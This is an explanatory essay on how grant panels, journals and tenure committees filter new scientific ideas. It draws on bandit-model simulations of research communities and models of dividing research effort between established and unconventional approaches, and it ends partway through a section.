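# Consensus filters and novel ideas: how scientific communities balance exploration against exploitation

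## What is a consensus filter, and what would make one unable to judge new ideas?

A consensus filter lets an idea through only if enough established experts approve of it. Science relies on three main ones. Grant panels decide which research gets money, journals decide which results are published with a mark of approval, and tenure committees decide who can make a career of research. For as long as these filters have existed, critics have complained that they favour established ideas. Defenders answer that most unconventional ideas are wrong and that somebody has to choose. Both could be right, because the complaint combines several different faults, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

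### How the gates work

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, runs the best-known grant panels. Scientists submit applications describing work they have yet to do, and NIH assigns each one to three reviewers. US regulations make innovation one of the five criteria for judging applications, along with significance, investigators, approach and environment. The Medical University of South Carolina's *NIH Peer Review* (2024) outlines the current framework, in which reviewers group the five criteria into three factors, score two of them and check the third only for sufficiency.

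The full committee then discusses the stronger applications, usually about half. Every member without a conflict of interest scores each one, and proposals are usually ranked by the average score, called the panel mean. An advisory council gives a second opinion, and the leaders of the relevant institute make the final choice (Axios, *NIH moves to centralize peer review operations for grants and research*, 2025). In August 2026 NIH proposed to stop releasing the panel mean, even to its own institute leaders. They would learn only whether an application fell in the top quarter, the next quarter or the undiscussed half (NIH, *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes*, 2026). Panel members would still score applications as before.

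A journal editor judges each submission first and can reject it without consulting anyone. Most rejections happen at this stage. The editor sends the remaining papers to referees, the authors respond to the criticisms in at least one round of revision, and the editor then decides. The physicist Dan Elton, in *A Defense of Peer Review*, estimates that the whole process takes three months to a year.

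Tenure committees judge people. In the usual American process, a department collects letters from established scholars elsewhere, its senior members vote, and the university's administration confirms or overturns the vote. Grants and publications make up much of the candidate's file, so the decisions of grant panels and journals count again. Scholars who get tenure then sit on those panels and referee papers.

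### Why science filters at all

Money is scarce, and so is the attention of qualified reviewers. NIH reported in *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (September 2026) that it had more than 35,000 applications under review for a single funding round, already above the previous record of 33,640. To cope, it kept a rule that most committees discuss only 30 to 35 per cent of applications. Those in the middle third can win funding without any discussion.

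Most new ideas also yield little. *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science* (Franzoni and Stephan, 2021) describes the returns to research as heavily skewed, with many projects bringing a modest advance or none and a few bringing a great leap. Pursuing the ideas that fail takes effort. By Elton's count, scientists wrote about 300 papers on N-rays, a form of radiation that does not exist, 500 on polywater, a supposed new form of water, and 3,200 on cold fusion.

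In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic defence of filtering. He argued that journals would be flooded with the work of "cranks, frauds and bunglers" if referees did not turn it away, and that referees must often reject a paper merely because its conclusions look unsound in the light of current knowledge. He also gave an example in which the filter worked after publication. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, reported that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire gave up energies of as much as a hundred electron volts, a revolutionary result if true. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault in the experiment, but none of them believed the result or thought the experiment worth repeating. Polanyi judged that they missed nothing by ignoring it. He conceded that rejecting implausible results may suppress original work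 of high merit "for a time", but thought the risk worth taking.

### How review by outside experts became standard

The historian Melinda Baldwin's *In referees we trust?* (Physics Today, 2017) traces written reports by expert referees to 1831, when the Cambridge polymath William Whewell suggested them to the Royal Society in London. Scientists often date refereeing to 1665, when Henry Oldenburg founded the Society's *Philosophical Transactions*, but Oldenburg mostly printed what interested him. Expert refereeing spread slowly. When the editor of *Physical Review* sent a paper by Albert Einstein and Nathan Rosen to a referee in 1936, Einstein was offended, took the paper elsewhere and never submitted research there again. *Physical Review* adopted systematic refereeing only in the 1960s, *Nature* did not require it until 1973, and *The Lancet* did not until 1976.

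Public money hastened the change. By 1953 US government spending on science was 25 times its pre-war level, and new funding bodies wanted advice on how to spend it. Officials at NIH and at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which Congress established in 1950, still made the final decisions and treated expert opinion as one consideration. In 1975, members of Congress attacked NSF for supporting work they considered wasteful or morally objectionable, and a House subcommittee held six days of hearings. NSF's leaders responded by promising applicants full copies of their reviews and giving reviewers' opinions more weight. Scientists defended "peer review", a phrase that had first described grant committees, as the only valid way to choose between proposals. By the end of the Cold War, journals and funders could not easily gain respect without peer review.

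The arrangement is in dispute again. In *Peer review*, a 2026 conference talk, Baldwin says that since January 2025 the US administration has dismissed scientists from grant panels and issued an executive order putting political appointees in charge of grantmaking.

### Exploration and exploitation

A commuter knows that the main road takes thirty minutes. She tried the back road once, on a wet day, and it took forty. If she takes the main road every morning, she is exploiting, which means choosing the option that currently looks best. If she sometimes takes the back road, she is exploring, which means trying a less proven option, partly to learn how good it is. Exploring will probably make her late, but it is the only way she can find out whether the wet morning misled her. Statisticians study such choices with a model called the two-armed bandit, named after a slot machine with two levers.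 Each lever pays out at its own rate, and the player can learn at least one of the rates only by pulling that lever.

The organisation theorist James March (1991) argued in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* that the benefits of exploration come later and are less certain than those of exploitation. Groups that learn from their own results therefore drift towards what they already do well, and may end up in what he called "suboptimal stable equilibria". He simulated an organisation whose members learn from a shared code of accepted beliefs while the code learns from its best-informed members. Eventually everyone agreed and beliefs stopped changing, whether or not they were accurate. Groups whose members adopted the code more slowly ended up knowing more, because their differences lasted longer. Such a period, in which a community pursues several approaches before settling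 on one, is called transient diversity.

Polanyi had seen a similar tension in the standards scientists use to judge one another's work. They ask whether a contribution is plausible, scientifically valuable and original. The first two standards encourage conformity, while the third encourages dissent. Each scientist can judge only a small part of science, but that part overlaps with what scientists in neighbouring fields can judge. Together, these overlapping judgements form a common scientific opinion that has authority over appointments, journals and grants.

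The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought the tension existed within each researcher. In his 1959 lecture "The Essential Tension," he argued that nearly all research, even by the greatest scientists, is done within a settled consensus that researchers absorb in training, and that it takes people steeped in a tradition to find where it breaks down. He therefore rejected the popular picture of the creative scientist as free of preconceptions. Kuhn also raised the separate problem of whether people steeped in a tradition can judge a rival framework fairly. Polanyi and Kuhn both thought that discipline serves discovery in the long run. March's simulation gives a reason to doubt this, because its members can no longer improve the code once they all agree with it.

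### Novelty, risk and the moment of judgment

Novelty is how far a piece of work departs from existing knowledge. Researchers often measure it by looking for unusual combinations of keywords or cited journals. Risk is how uncertain a project's success is. The two are different, though people tend to treat them as one. Franzoni and Stephan illustrate the difference with James Allison, who had spent most of his career on antibodies that block CTLA-4, a molecule that restrains the immune system. Continuing that work was a gamble because other attempts to turn the immune system against cancer had disappointed and drug companies had lost interest. It led to an approved cancer drug in 2011 and a share of a Nobel Prize in 2018. Conversely, archaeologists who dig at a newly identified site can be nearly sure of finding something, possibly something nobody has seen before. A panel that marks down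 projects unlikely to succeed may simply be careful with public money, but that doesn't justify marking down unfamiliar work that is likely to succeed.

The timing of the judgment matters too. Proposal (ex ante) review takes place before the research and results (ex post) review after it, so proposal reviewers have to guess whether the method will work. The physicists who first proposed IceCube, a detector at the South Pole for nearly massless particles called neutrinos, assumed that the ice would be clear enough at a depth of about 500 metres. It was clear enough only about 1,000 metres deeper, but no referee could have known this because nobody had yet drilled.

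Kevin Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, points out that a finished manuscript shows that the researchers could carry out the work, so reviewers of results no longer face that uncertainty. But it may take years to learn whether the result is valid, how far it generalises and what it is worth, and referees do not normally repeat the study. In both settings, then, reviewers have to make a prediction about a contribution meant to go beyond existing knowledge, using only that knowledge.

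Rejection also has different consequences for papers and proposals. Authors can take a rejected paper to another journal, where readers may later find out whether it was valuable, but a rejected proposal may never become research.

### Three charges, and what would prove them

A filter is biased against novelty if a new idea passes less often than an equally good familiar one. It lacks discrimination if correct and incorrect new ideas pass at the same rate, so its verdict doesn't help tell them apart. Lock-in happens when a community settles on an inferior theory and stops producing the evidence, or the people, that could correct it. Bias and lack of discrimination can occur separately or together, as these invented pass rates illustrate.

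| Hypothetical filter | Correct familiar ideas that pass | Correct new ideas that pass | Incorrect new ideas that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair and informative | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| Biased but informative | 40% | 20% | 2% |
| Unbiased, no discrimination | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Biased, no discrimination | 40% | 10% | 10% |

A consensus filter can be biased against new ideas and still be informative. It treats innovators unfairly, but a new idea that passes it is far more likely to be right than one that fails. An unbiased filter treats innovators fairly, but if it passes right and wrong new ideas at the same rate, it is no better than choosing among them at random.

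To establish bias, an investigator has to compare new and familiar work of equal quality. A low pass rate for novel work is not enough, because novel submissions may more often be poor. Boudreau doubts that an experiment can change a proposal's novelty and nothing else, since novelty, rigour and importance are bundled together in real work. A more practical approach is to track accepted papers. If novel papers that barely got in later do better than familiar papers that barely got in, the editors were probably holding novel papers to a higher standard.

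Showing that a filter cannot tell good new ideas from bad ones requires evidence about both right and wrong ideas, including those it accepted and those it rejected. A list of great discoveries that referees turned down covers only right ideas that were rejected, and because most bold ideas fail, even a good filter will make some such mistakes. Disagreement between reviewers is weaker evidence than it looks. Boudreau expects experts with different specialities to notice different strengths and flaws in the same submission, so their combined verdict could still be informative. Agreement also proves little, since experts can share an error.

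Both comparisons need some measure of how good the work was. Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025), in *The present and future of peer review*, observe that there is no agreed standard even for the quality of a review. Researchers often use citations instead, but citations come from the same community that runs the filter. If that community has settled on an error, its members will cite work that contains it.

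Lock-in, in which a scientific community never corrects an error, is the hardest failure of a consensus filter to prove, because a long delay does not establish it. We can identify a theory as wrongly rejected only after the error has been corrected, and a community that is still locked in would not know it. Historical cases can therefore show delays and narrow escapes, but the claim that an error could last permanently needs a model of how it would persist and evidence that real communities meet the model's conditions. Work on the rejected theory must have stopped because the filter withheld money, publication or posts, and no other funder, country or discipline can have kept it going.

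### What "structural" means

Any of the three faults could have ordinary causes, such as reviewers who are tired, jealous or out of their depth, and a funder can respond by choosing them better or giving them more time. A structural fault comes from the design of the filter and would remain even if every judge were competent and fair. Suppose a funder can fund one proposal in ten and ranks them by the panel's average score. A proposal that half the panel thinks brilliant and half thinks hopeless will lose to one that everybody thinks rather good, even though nobody judged carelessly or in bad faith.

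Reviewers must judge new knowledge by existing knowledge, a limit Boudreau calls "structural rather than incidental". It would affect a single editor or a wealthy patron as much as a committee, and it makes verdicts uncertain but not worthless. Showing that consensus itself is at fault requires comparing it with another way of choosing among the same submissions. A funder might, for instance, draw lots among the sound proposals, or give each reviewer a golden ticket, which lets one person advance a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. If no such alternative picks out good new ideas any better, the problem is the difficulty of judging them, not the rule that experts must agree.

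## Can a community that follows the evidence settle on the worse theory?

A scientific community can settle on the worse theory even without grant panels, referees or tenure committees to filter out new ideas. Economists and philosophers have built a model with no such filters, in which every scientist is honest and open to new ideas. Each shares her results, reads evidence correctly and works on whichever theory looks better to her. The community still sometimes abandons the better theory and never comes back to it.

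### How the model works

Bala and Goyal devised the model in *Learning from Neighbours* (1998) to study how people learn from one another's experience, as farmers do when they don't know how well a new crop will grow. Zollman applied it to science in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007).

The model is a two-armed bandit in which only one arm has an unknown success rate. Option A might be the established treatment for a disease, and everyone knows how often it works. Option B is a new treatment that works either more often than A or less often, and nobody knows which. The scientists start with different degrees of belief that B is better, on a scale from 0 (certain that it isn't) to 1 (certain that it is). They then repeat the following round.

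1. Each scientist chooses the option she thinks better, so she tries B if her belief is above 0.5 and A if it is below.
2. She tries that option a fixed number of times and counts the successes.
3. She tells her contacts the result and hears theirs.
4. She revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

She learns nothing about B by trying A, because she already knew how often A works. If every scientist's belief falls below 0.5, they all choose A, collect no more evidence about B, and never change their beliefs again. Abandoning B when it is better is the only mistake that can last. If B is worse, the scientists who keep trying it keep collecting evidence against it, and Zollman notes that the community is then certain to end up with A.

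Bala and Goyal proved that if news can travel between any two members of a community through some chain of contacts, everyone gets the same payoff in the long run. So if one option is better than the other, they all end up choosing the same one, though it may be the worse one.

### A worked example

Suppose treatment A works half the time, and treatment B works either 60 or 40 per cent of the time. A scientist gives B a probability of 0.6 of being the better treatment. She tries it on ten patients and four recover.

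A recovery is 1.5 times as likely if B is the better treatment (0.6 against 0.4), so under Bayes' rule each recovery multiplies the odds on B by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5. Four recoveries cancel four of the failures, and the remaining two failures divide the odds by 1.5 twice. This takes her odds on B from 3:2 to 2:3. Her belief in B is now 0.4, so she goes back to A.

She has made no mistake, but even if B works 60 per cent of the time, four or fewer of ten patients will recover in about 17 per cent of such trials. A colleague who began with 0.9 confidence in B would fall only to 0.8 on the same result and would keep testing.

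| Recoveries in ten patients | Chance of this if B is better | New belief, starting from 0.6 | New belief, starting from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 4% | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 11% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 25% | 0.77 | 0.95 |

If the first scientist works alone and keeps testing in batches of ten, she will eventually abandon the better treatment in a little over a quarter of cases. Her colleague, working alone, will do so in about 6 per cent. If they share results, one person still trying B can keep the question open for everybody. For example, if six of the colleague's next ten patients recover and the first scientist hears of it, her belief rises from 0.4 back to 0.6 and she starts testing again.

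### Why sharing results can make things worse

Zollman illustrates the danger with four medical researchers who put the probability that a new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two try it. The new treatment is better, but each experiment has a 40 per cent chance of pointing slightly the wrong way, so both mislead 16 per cent of the time. If that happens and all four see both results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate falls to 0.46, and work on the better treatment ends. If she had seen only her own result, her estimate would have fallen to about 0.56, and she would have run another experiment.

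Zollman then simulated small communities under three patterns of communication, running each case 10,000 times with B as the better option. In the cycle, the researchers form a ring and each hears only from two neighbours. The wheel is a cycle in which one researcher is in touch with everyone. In the complete network, everyone hears from everyone. The cycle settled on B most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network, which reached agreement much faster than the other two. He also tried every possible network of six researchers. Every network found the better option in 80 to 90 per cent of runs, and the sparser ones generally did better.

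Sparse communities are less likely to settle on the worse theory because a run of unlucky results reaches fewer researchers. After disappointing trials of B, about four times as many researchers changed their choice in the complete network as in the most reliable one. When only one researcher was still trying B, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody trying it in the next round. Favorable results also spread slowly through a sparse network, so its members take longer to agree.

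Even an infinite number of researchers may settle on the worse theory. The working-paper version, Bala and Goyal's *Learning from Neighbors* (1996), describes an infinite line of people who each see their own result and those of the two people beside them. Everyone also sees the results of the same five people, whom Bala and Goyal call the Royal Family. Suppose each person tries B once per round, B works 60 per cent of the time and everybody starts with a belief in B between 0.5 and 0.69. In about 1 per cent of cases, all five royals fail on their first try. Everyone else then sees at most three successes, their own and their two neighbours', against five failures, and their belief in B drops below 0.5. Infinitely many people have just tried B, most of them successfully, and all of them abandon it simultaneously. Without the Royal Family, the line is certain to settle on B.

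Zollman found that the trouble came from the number of connections, not their unequal distribution. The complete network, in which everyone is equally visible, did worse than the wheel, in which everyone watches one central member, as scientists might watch a famous laboratory.

Stubbornness, like sparse communication, can help keep a community from settling too early on the worse theory. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, describe a later version of the model in which scientists start with their own estimates of how often an option works, based on different amounts of experience. Four successes in ten new trials will lower an estimate of 50 per cent to 45 per cent if it rests on ten earlier trials, but will barely change it if it rests on a thousand. Researchers who start with firm estimates keep testing for longer, and a bad early result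 does less damage. Among very stubborn researchers, the ranking of the networks reverses and the complete network does best, because only a great deal of shared evidence will change anyone's mind. Members of a cycle may still disagree after 10,000 rounds.

### How often sparse communication helps

Zollman set A's success rate at 0.5 and B's at 0.501, and each researcher made 1,000 trials a round. A researcher testing B will see fewer than 500 successes in about 46 per cent of rounds, so one round gives her almost no evidence about which option is better. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with success rates for B from 0.501 to 0.7, 1 to 6,000 trials per researcher each round, and communities of 4 to 100 researchers.

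With ten researchers making 1,000 trials each, the cycle's advantage over the complete network fell below two percentage points when B's success rate was 0.51 and disappeared from 0.525 upwards. At 0.525, researchers get a misleading batch of results only about 5 per cent of the time, and both kinds of community nearly always found the better option. The cycle's advantage was also small in larger communities. With B back at 0.501, a complete network of 100 researchers chose correctly 99.12 per cent of the time, against 100 per cent for the cycle. The complete network took 20 rounds on average, while the cycle took 1,977.

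The benefit of sparse communication therefore appears only when there are few researchers, each collects little data at a time, and the options are nearly equal. Zollman wrote that the ranking of the three networks stayed the same whatever the payoffs. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the ranking reverse, but over most of the range they tested, they could detect no difference between the networks.

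This also limits the harm the error does. A community that settles on a treatment that works 500 times in a thousand, instead of one that works 501 times, loses very little. The loss could be larger where data are scarce, since smaller batches strengthened the effect. The effect is more likely in research on a rare disease that a handful of clinics each see a few times a year than in a large field with big trials. The stakes are also higher if the options are rival explanations, because a false theory can predict almost as well as a true one for a long time and still misdirect later work.

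Rosenstock and colleagues suggest two better remedies for a shortage of evidence than limiting communication between researchers, because both let everybody keep learning from each other. Some researchers can go on testing an option that looks worse, or the field can demand more data before anyone draws a conclusion. In the worked example, a scientist who decides after ten patients drops the better treatment 17 per cent of the time, while one who waits for a hundred does so less than 2 per cent of the time.

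### Leaving the exploring to others

The scientists modelled so far never try an option they think is worse. In Kummerfeld and Zollman's *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (2016), each researcher usually takes the option with the better record but tries the other with a small fixed probability. Option A always yields 0, while B yields 1 on average but varies so much that about 46 per cent of its trials produce a loss. The cycle did better than the complete network when researchers rarely explored, but the complete network did better when they explored often, because they kept testing B even when everyone had seen its bad results. Both differences shrank when Rosenstock and colleagues made B's superiority easier to detect.

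A community does well if its members explore, but each member would rather leave it to someone else. Suppose an experiment on the unpopular option would take one researcher three months and save each of ten researchers, including her, one month. The community would save ten months of work by spending three. She would spend three months to save one, so she doesn't run it, and the other nine reason the same way.

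Kummerfeld and Zollman use this argument against the view that science works best when institutions leave scientists alone, a condition they call the scientific state of nature. They conclude that encouraging unpopular, risky work would sometimes produce better results.

The problem would remain even if scientists thought further ahead. In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, Cripps, Keller and Rady studied players who consider the future value of information. The risky option in their game may pay off, but only after a random delay, and everyone can learn from everyone else's attempts. The paper considers outcomes in which no player gains by changing strategy alone and each player's choice depends only on the group's current beliefs. In all of these outcomes, the players experiment too little because each hopes to rely on the others' attempts.

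### Who could keep a second approach alive

Restricting communication would be hard to defend outside a simulation. Scientists want their results read, and a funder that cancelled conferences or slowed down journals would need to know beforehand that the field was in the narrow range where this helps, because anywhere else it would only delay everyone. Temporary isolation for a particular purpose is easier to justify. The four teams that produced images of a black hole from the Event Horizon Telescope's data worked separately and compared pictures only at the end, so one team's mistake could not influence the others. However, they were guarding against a shared error in answering one question, not dividing their effort between rival theories.

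It is also hard to say how stubborn scientists should be. In simulations, a mild tendency to ignore unwelcome evidence makes groups more accurate, and so does slight distrust between two camps. With a little more of either, the camps stop learning from each other and never agree. Real fields also include people with a commercial interest in the answer. Rosenstock and colleagues cite work by Holman and Bruner on communities in which some members push one answer whatever the evidence, and the well-connected communities did better. Prolonged disagreement can also serve outside interests, as when tobacco companies paid for research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease.

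Funders are in a better position to help. A public agency can put most of its budget into the leading approach and a small share into its rivals. It can also give long grants to the few laboratories that still work on an unpopular approach. Long grants matter most where changing direction means buying new equipment or retraining staff. Someone who builds computer models can switch topics quickly, but a brain-imaging laboratory may not be able to. The agency should probably pay researchers extra for this work, since they benefit everyone else by accepting a lower chance of making a discovery themselves.

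Agencies control only part of the research, though. In the United States, businesses pay for about 72 per cent of research and development and need not publish what they find. In the model, a group that reads everyone's results but withholds its own tends to do better than the rest. With less evidence, the others take longer to settle and keep testing both options, and the secretive group learns from their work. Requiring companies to release results after a fixed period would let everyone else benefit too. Recruiting scientists from more varied backgrounds, and taking their work seriously, may also widen the range of approaches in a field without requiring anyone to reason badly or hide data.

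A funder that wants to support exploration may prevent it by relying on an ordinary grant panel. Suppose Zollman's four medical researchers, whose beliefs in the new treatment are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, sit on a panel that funds whichever treatment its members on average think better. Their average is 0.4975, so the panel rejects the new treatment, which two of the four would have tested if left to themselves. The consensus filter ends exploration before anyone has treated a patient, although no panel member is biased and half of them favour the new treatment. The funder therefore has to pay for exploration from a part of the budget that the panel's average does not control.

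### When scientists defer to one another

Scientists can also average their beliefs without a panel. Many philosophers hold that if you disagree with someone as competent and well informed as yourself, you should move towards her view. They call this conciliation. In *The Mix Matters*, Justin, Šešelja and colleagues added conciliation to the bandit model. In each round, researchers choose an option, test it, share the data and update their beliefs as before. They then tell one another their beliefs, and each adopts the average. The comparison group shares data but ignores other people's opinions.

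Researchers who always tried the option they thought better did significantly worse when they averaged their beliefs. Averaging left them all with the same belief, so they all tested the same option, and a misleading early result could end work on the better one in a single round. The harm disappeared when each researcher tried the less favoured option once every 200 rounds on average. In a group of ten, this means that somebody explores about once every twenty rounds. Over the 10,000 rounds of the simulation, even a group that had turned against the better option would make about 500,000 trials of it.

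Justin and colleagues also modelled researchers who switch only after the other option has looked better for some time. With a delay of ten rounds, averaging still did harm. With a delay of fifty, a group of ten found the better option in 93.1 per cent of runs when its members averaged and 95.7 per cent when they did not. Scientists can agree that a theory is probably wrong and still have someone test it.

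These simulations used success rates of 0.501 and 0.5 and groups of at most twelve, close to the settings where Rosenstock and colleagues found that communication matters most. Averaging may do less damage when the better option is easier to recognise. The figures also depend on thousands of rounds of testing, and few real communities get as many chances to correct themselves.

### What the models can show about real fields

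The bandit model shows that lock-in can occur without prejudice, incompetence or a gatekeeper, but not how often it occurs in real fields. Rosenstock and colleagues call such models "how-potentially" stories, which draw attention to a possibility worth investigating. They do not think anyone can say which model settings match which real communities, and their own results made them less confident that cutting communication would help. They are more confident that a community needs a period of diversity before it settles, because this held in all the models they discuss.

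Lock-in in the simplest version of the model depends on two assumptions that Zollman acknowledges might cause concern. Everyone knows exactly how well A works, and everyone knows the few values that B's success rate can take. If scientists are also unsure how well A works, a series of poor results with A can send them back to B. Work on A may also produce evidence about B by accident, and in many sciences a single experiment can bear on both theories. Philosophers often illustrate premature agreement with the long neglect of the bacterial explanation of stomach ulcers, but a historical case fits the model only if evidence for the rejected idea stopped arriving.

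The model also has a fixed set of scientists. Real fields gain undecided students, and neighbouring disciplines may keep testing an idea that its original field has dropped. Both make permanent lock-in less likely. But a simulated scientist can return to B as soon as her belief rises above 0.5, whereas a real field that has ignored an approach for thirty years may have nobody left who knows how to do the experiments.

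Everyone in the model also agrees on what a success is and how much it should count, while scientists who hold rival theories often disagree about this. Option B is available from the start, whereas in science somebody has to think of it. Models of search over many approaches relax this last assumption.

Experiments with people offer some support for the worry about communication. Choi, Goyal and colleagues, in *Learning in Networks*, gave each participant a private clue, asked for a guess, and then let participants see their neighbours' guesses and revise their own. A wrong consensus was more likely to persist in a network with a Royal Family than in the other two kinds they tried. But participants saw guesses instead of trial results and did not choose which evidence to collect. The experiment therefore tests whether highly visible people can mislead a crowd, but not whether a community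 stops gathering the evidence that would correct it.

Zollman (2025) concludes in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a survey of the field, that there is no unequivocal answer even to whether more connections help people form reliable beliefs. It depends on the learning problem and on how the people in the network behave. Before using the bandit model, a funder would need to know whether anyone is still working on the approach that looks worse, which is easy to find out. The funder would also need to know how close the rival approaches are and how much data each group can collect, which are harder to find out.

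## How should a community divide its effort between established and unconventional approaches?

A community often does best when some of its members work on an approach that all of them think will probably fail. The first researcher on a neglected method may improve its chances of success much more than a tenth researcher would improve those of a popular one. But whoever works on the neglected method will probably fail, so members choosing for themselves would not divide their effort in the way that is best for the group.

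Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a ruler who could assign every scientist to a theory, and asked how the ruler's choices would differ from the scientists' own. By the 1790s only a handful of chemists, including Joseph Priestley, still defended phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released. Priestley was probably unreasonable to hold out as long as he did, but Kitcher thought it was no bad thing for chemistry that somebody gave the theory every chance. He took the same view of Alexander du Toit, a geologist who went on developing continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. Their colleagues could not have known in advance that du Toit would turn out to be right and Priestley wrong.

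### Ten scientists and two methods

Suppose ten scientists want to solve a problem and have two methods to choose from. Exactly one method can work, and everyone thinks there is a 0.8 probability that it is the first. If n people work on the right method, they succeed with probability 1 − 0.5^n, so one person would succeed half the time and two people three-quarters of the time.

If all ten choose the favourite, the group succeeds with probability 0.80. If six choose the favourite and four the other method, the probability is 0.8 × 0.984 + 0.2 × 0.9375, or 0.975, which is the best the group can do. Moving four people lowers the chance of succeeding with the favourite by only about one percentage point, and adds almost 19 points from cases where the favourite is wrong.

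| On the favourite | On the other method | Group's chance of success | Prize chance for each person on the favourite | Prize chance for each person on the other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.799 | 0.080 | – |
| 9 | 1 | 0.898 | 0.089 | 0.100 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.947 | 0.100 | 0.075 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.969 | 0.113 | 0.058 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.975 | 0.131 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.969 | 0.155 | 0.039 |

Kitcher derived a general formula for cases like this one. With N scientists, the best number to assign to the favourite is N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂)/2k, where p₁ and p₂ are the two methods' chances of success with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly extra people improve those chances. In the example, k is ln 2 and the favourite is four times as promising, so the formula assigns it 5 + 1 = 6 of the 10 scientists. The second term doesn't depend on N, so two scientists should both work on the favourite and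 a hundred should split 51 to 49, although with groups that large the exact split hardly matters.

The best split also depends on how hard the problem is. If one person working on the right method had only a one-in-ten chance of solving it, all ten should work on the favourite, because they could not make enough progress on both methods.

### How the pursuit of credit spreads people out

Scientists who care only about finding the truth for themselves will all pick the method most likely to succeed. Kitcher compared them with "ruthless egoists" who want a prize for the discovery. He assumed that if a method succeeds, everyone working on it is equally likely to win the prize. Each person's chance of winning is then the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it, as the last two columns of the table show.

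If all ten researchers start on the favoured method, each has a 0.080 chance of winning the prize. One of them can raise her chance to 0.100 by switching to the other method, so she does. A second would lower his chance from 0.089 to 0.075 by joining her, so he stays. With nine on the favoured method and one on the other, the group's chance of success is 0.90. Competition for the prize has closed a little over half the gap between 0.80, the group's chance when everyone uses the favoured method, and 0.975, its chance with a split of six and four. In this example, tripling the prize for a discovery made with the unpopular method would close the rest, because researchers would keep switching until they reached that split.

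Science's priority rule gives nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first, however close the others were. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) explains the rule as a way of allocating researchers among competing programmes to benefit society as much as possible. A second discovery of the same thing usually adds little benefit, so rewarding only the first discourages researchers from crowding into one programme.

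The pursuit of credit can still fail to spread scientists across methods, because some methods achieve almost nothing until enough people work on them. A scientist who switches to such a method alone has little hope of a prize. Kitcher showed that a large community of credit-seekers may therefore all stay with the favoured method, just as truth-seekers do. His remedy was the laboratory head, who can move a whole group of students and staff to another method at once.

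In Kitcher's model, scientists also know each method's odds of success. He answered that real scientists need only a rough sense that too many people are working on a method. A more practical difficulty is that a scientist who wants to switch methods may need a grant. If the panel always prefers the project that is more likely to succeed, it will reject the applicant whom the prize has persuaded to try the less promising method.

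### Searching an unknown landscape

Kitcher's model assumes that scientists know the available methods from the start. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) instead models scientists who must first find the good approaches. It represents a research topic as a landscape in which each point is one way of studying the topic, with its own question, instruments, analysis and background theory. The height of a point is the importance of what that approach would reveal. The landscape is a grid of 10,201 points, mostly flat, with two hills.

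Weisberg and Muldoon compared three kinds of simulated scientist searching a landscape of research approaches with two hills. Controls ignore everyone else and climb whenever the ground rises. Followers move to the best neighbouring approach that somebody has already tried. Mavericks prefer neighbouring approaches that nobody has tried. Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99 per cent of runs, in 80 steps on average, while ten followers never found both. Four hundred followers explored only 17 per cent of the two hills, but with ten mavericks added, the community explored 28 per cent. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks stimulate followers. Since it probably costs more to be a maverick, they thought the ideal community would have many followers and a few mavericks.

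The conclusion about followers came from a programming error. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, read the original code and found that followers would move to a visited point that was merely as good as their own. A follower alone on flat ground took one step, went back because its previous position was no worse, and kept moving between the two points forever. The controls also had a fault that kept them still 98 per cent of the time on flat ground, which is why they did worse than scientists who wandered at random.

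| How ten scientists searched | Runs that found both peaks | Average steps in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 |
| Wandering at random, then climbing | 98.9% | 249 |
| Walking in a straight line, ignoring the hills | 99.8% | 1,855 |
| Controls, original program | 95% | 6,075 |
| Followers, original program | 0% | – |

With the follower rule corrected and no mavericks present, a hundred followers explored 23 per cent of the hills. When Alexander and colleagues added fifty mavericks, the followers explored 21 per cent. The whole improvement came from the mavericks' own exploration, and the mavericks explored less when there were more followers.

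This undermines the claim that a community needs people with different habits of search. It doesn't affect Kitcher's argument that people should work on different projects, because his prize-seekers all choose in the same way and still spread out across projects. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, pointed out that the original model favoured a community entirely of mavericks, a result she attributed to implausible modelling choices. In her own landscape model, a mixture of explorers and followers did help, but only under some conditions.

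Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, found that diversity and learning from others help only when the problem is difficult enough. On an easy landscape, almost any search method will find the peak. Alexander and colleagues also tested landscapes with many peaks and concluded that dividing labour helps only if the landscape has certain features, which scientists may be unable to discover. A funder deciding how many unconventional projects to support must therefore guess at the structure of the problem as well as the merits of the projects.

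### Copying a better solution instead of the best

Scientists can explore without accepting a worse bet. *Better than Best* (Wu 2023) models an approach as twenty yes-or-no choices, such as whether to use a certain tool, which gives more than a million possible approaches. The value of each choice depends on several of the others, so many approaches can't be improved by changing any one choice, and a scientist who changes one at a time will usually get stuck on one of the weaker ones. The main way to get unstuck is to copy someone else's approach.

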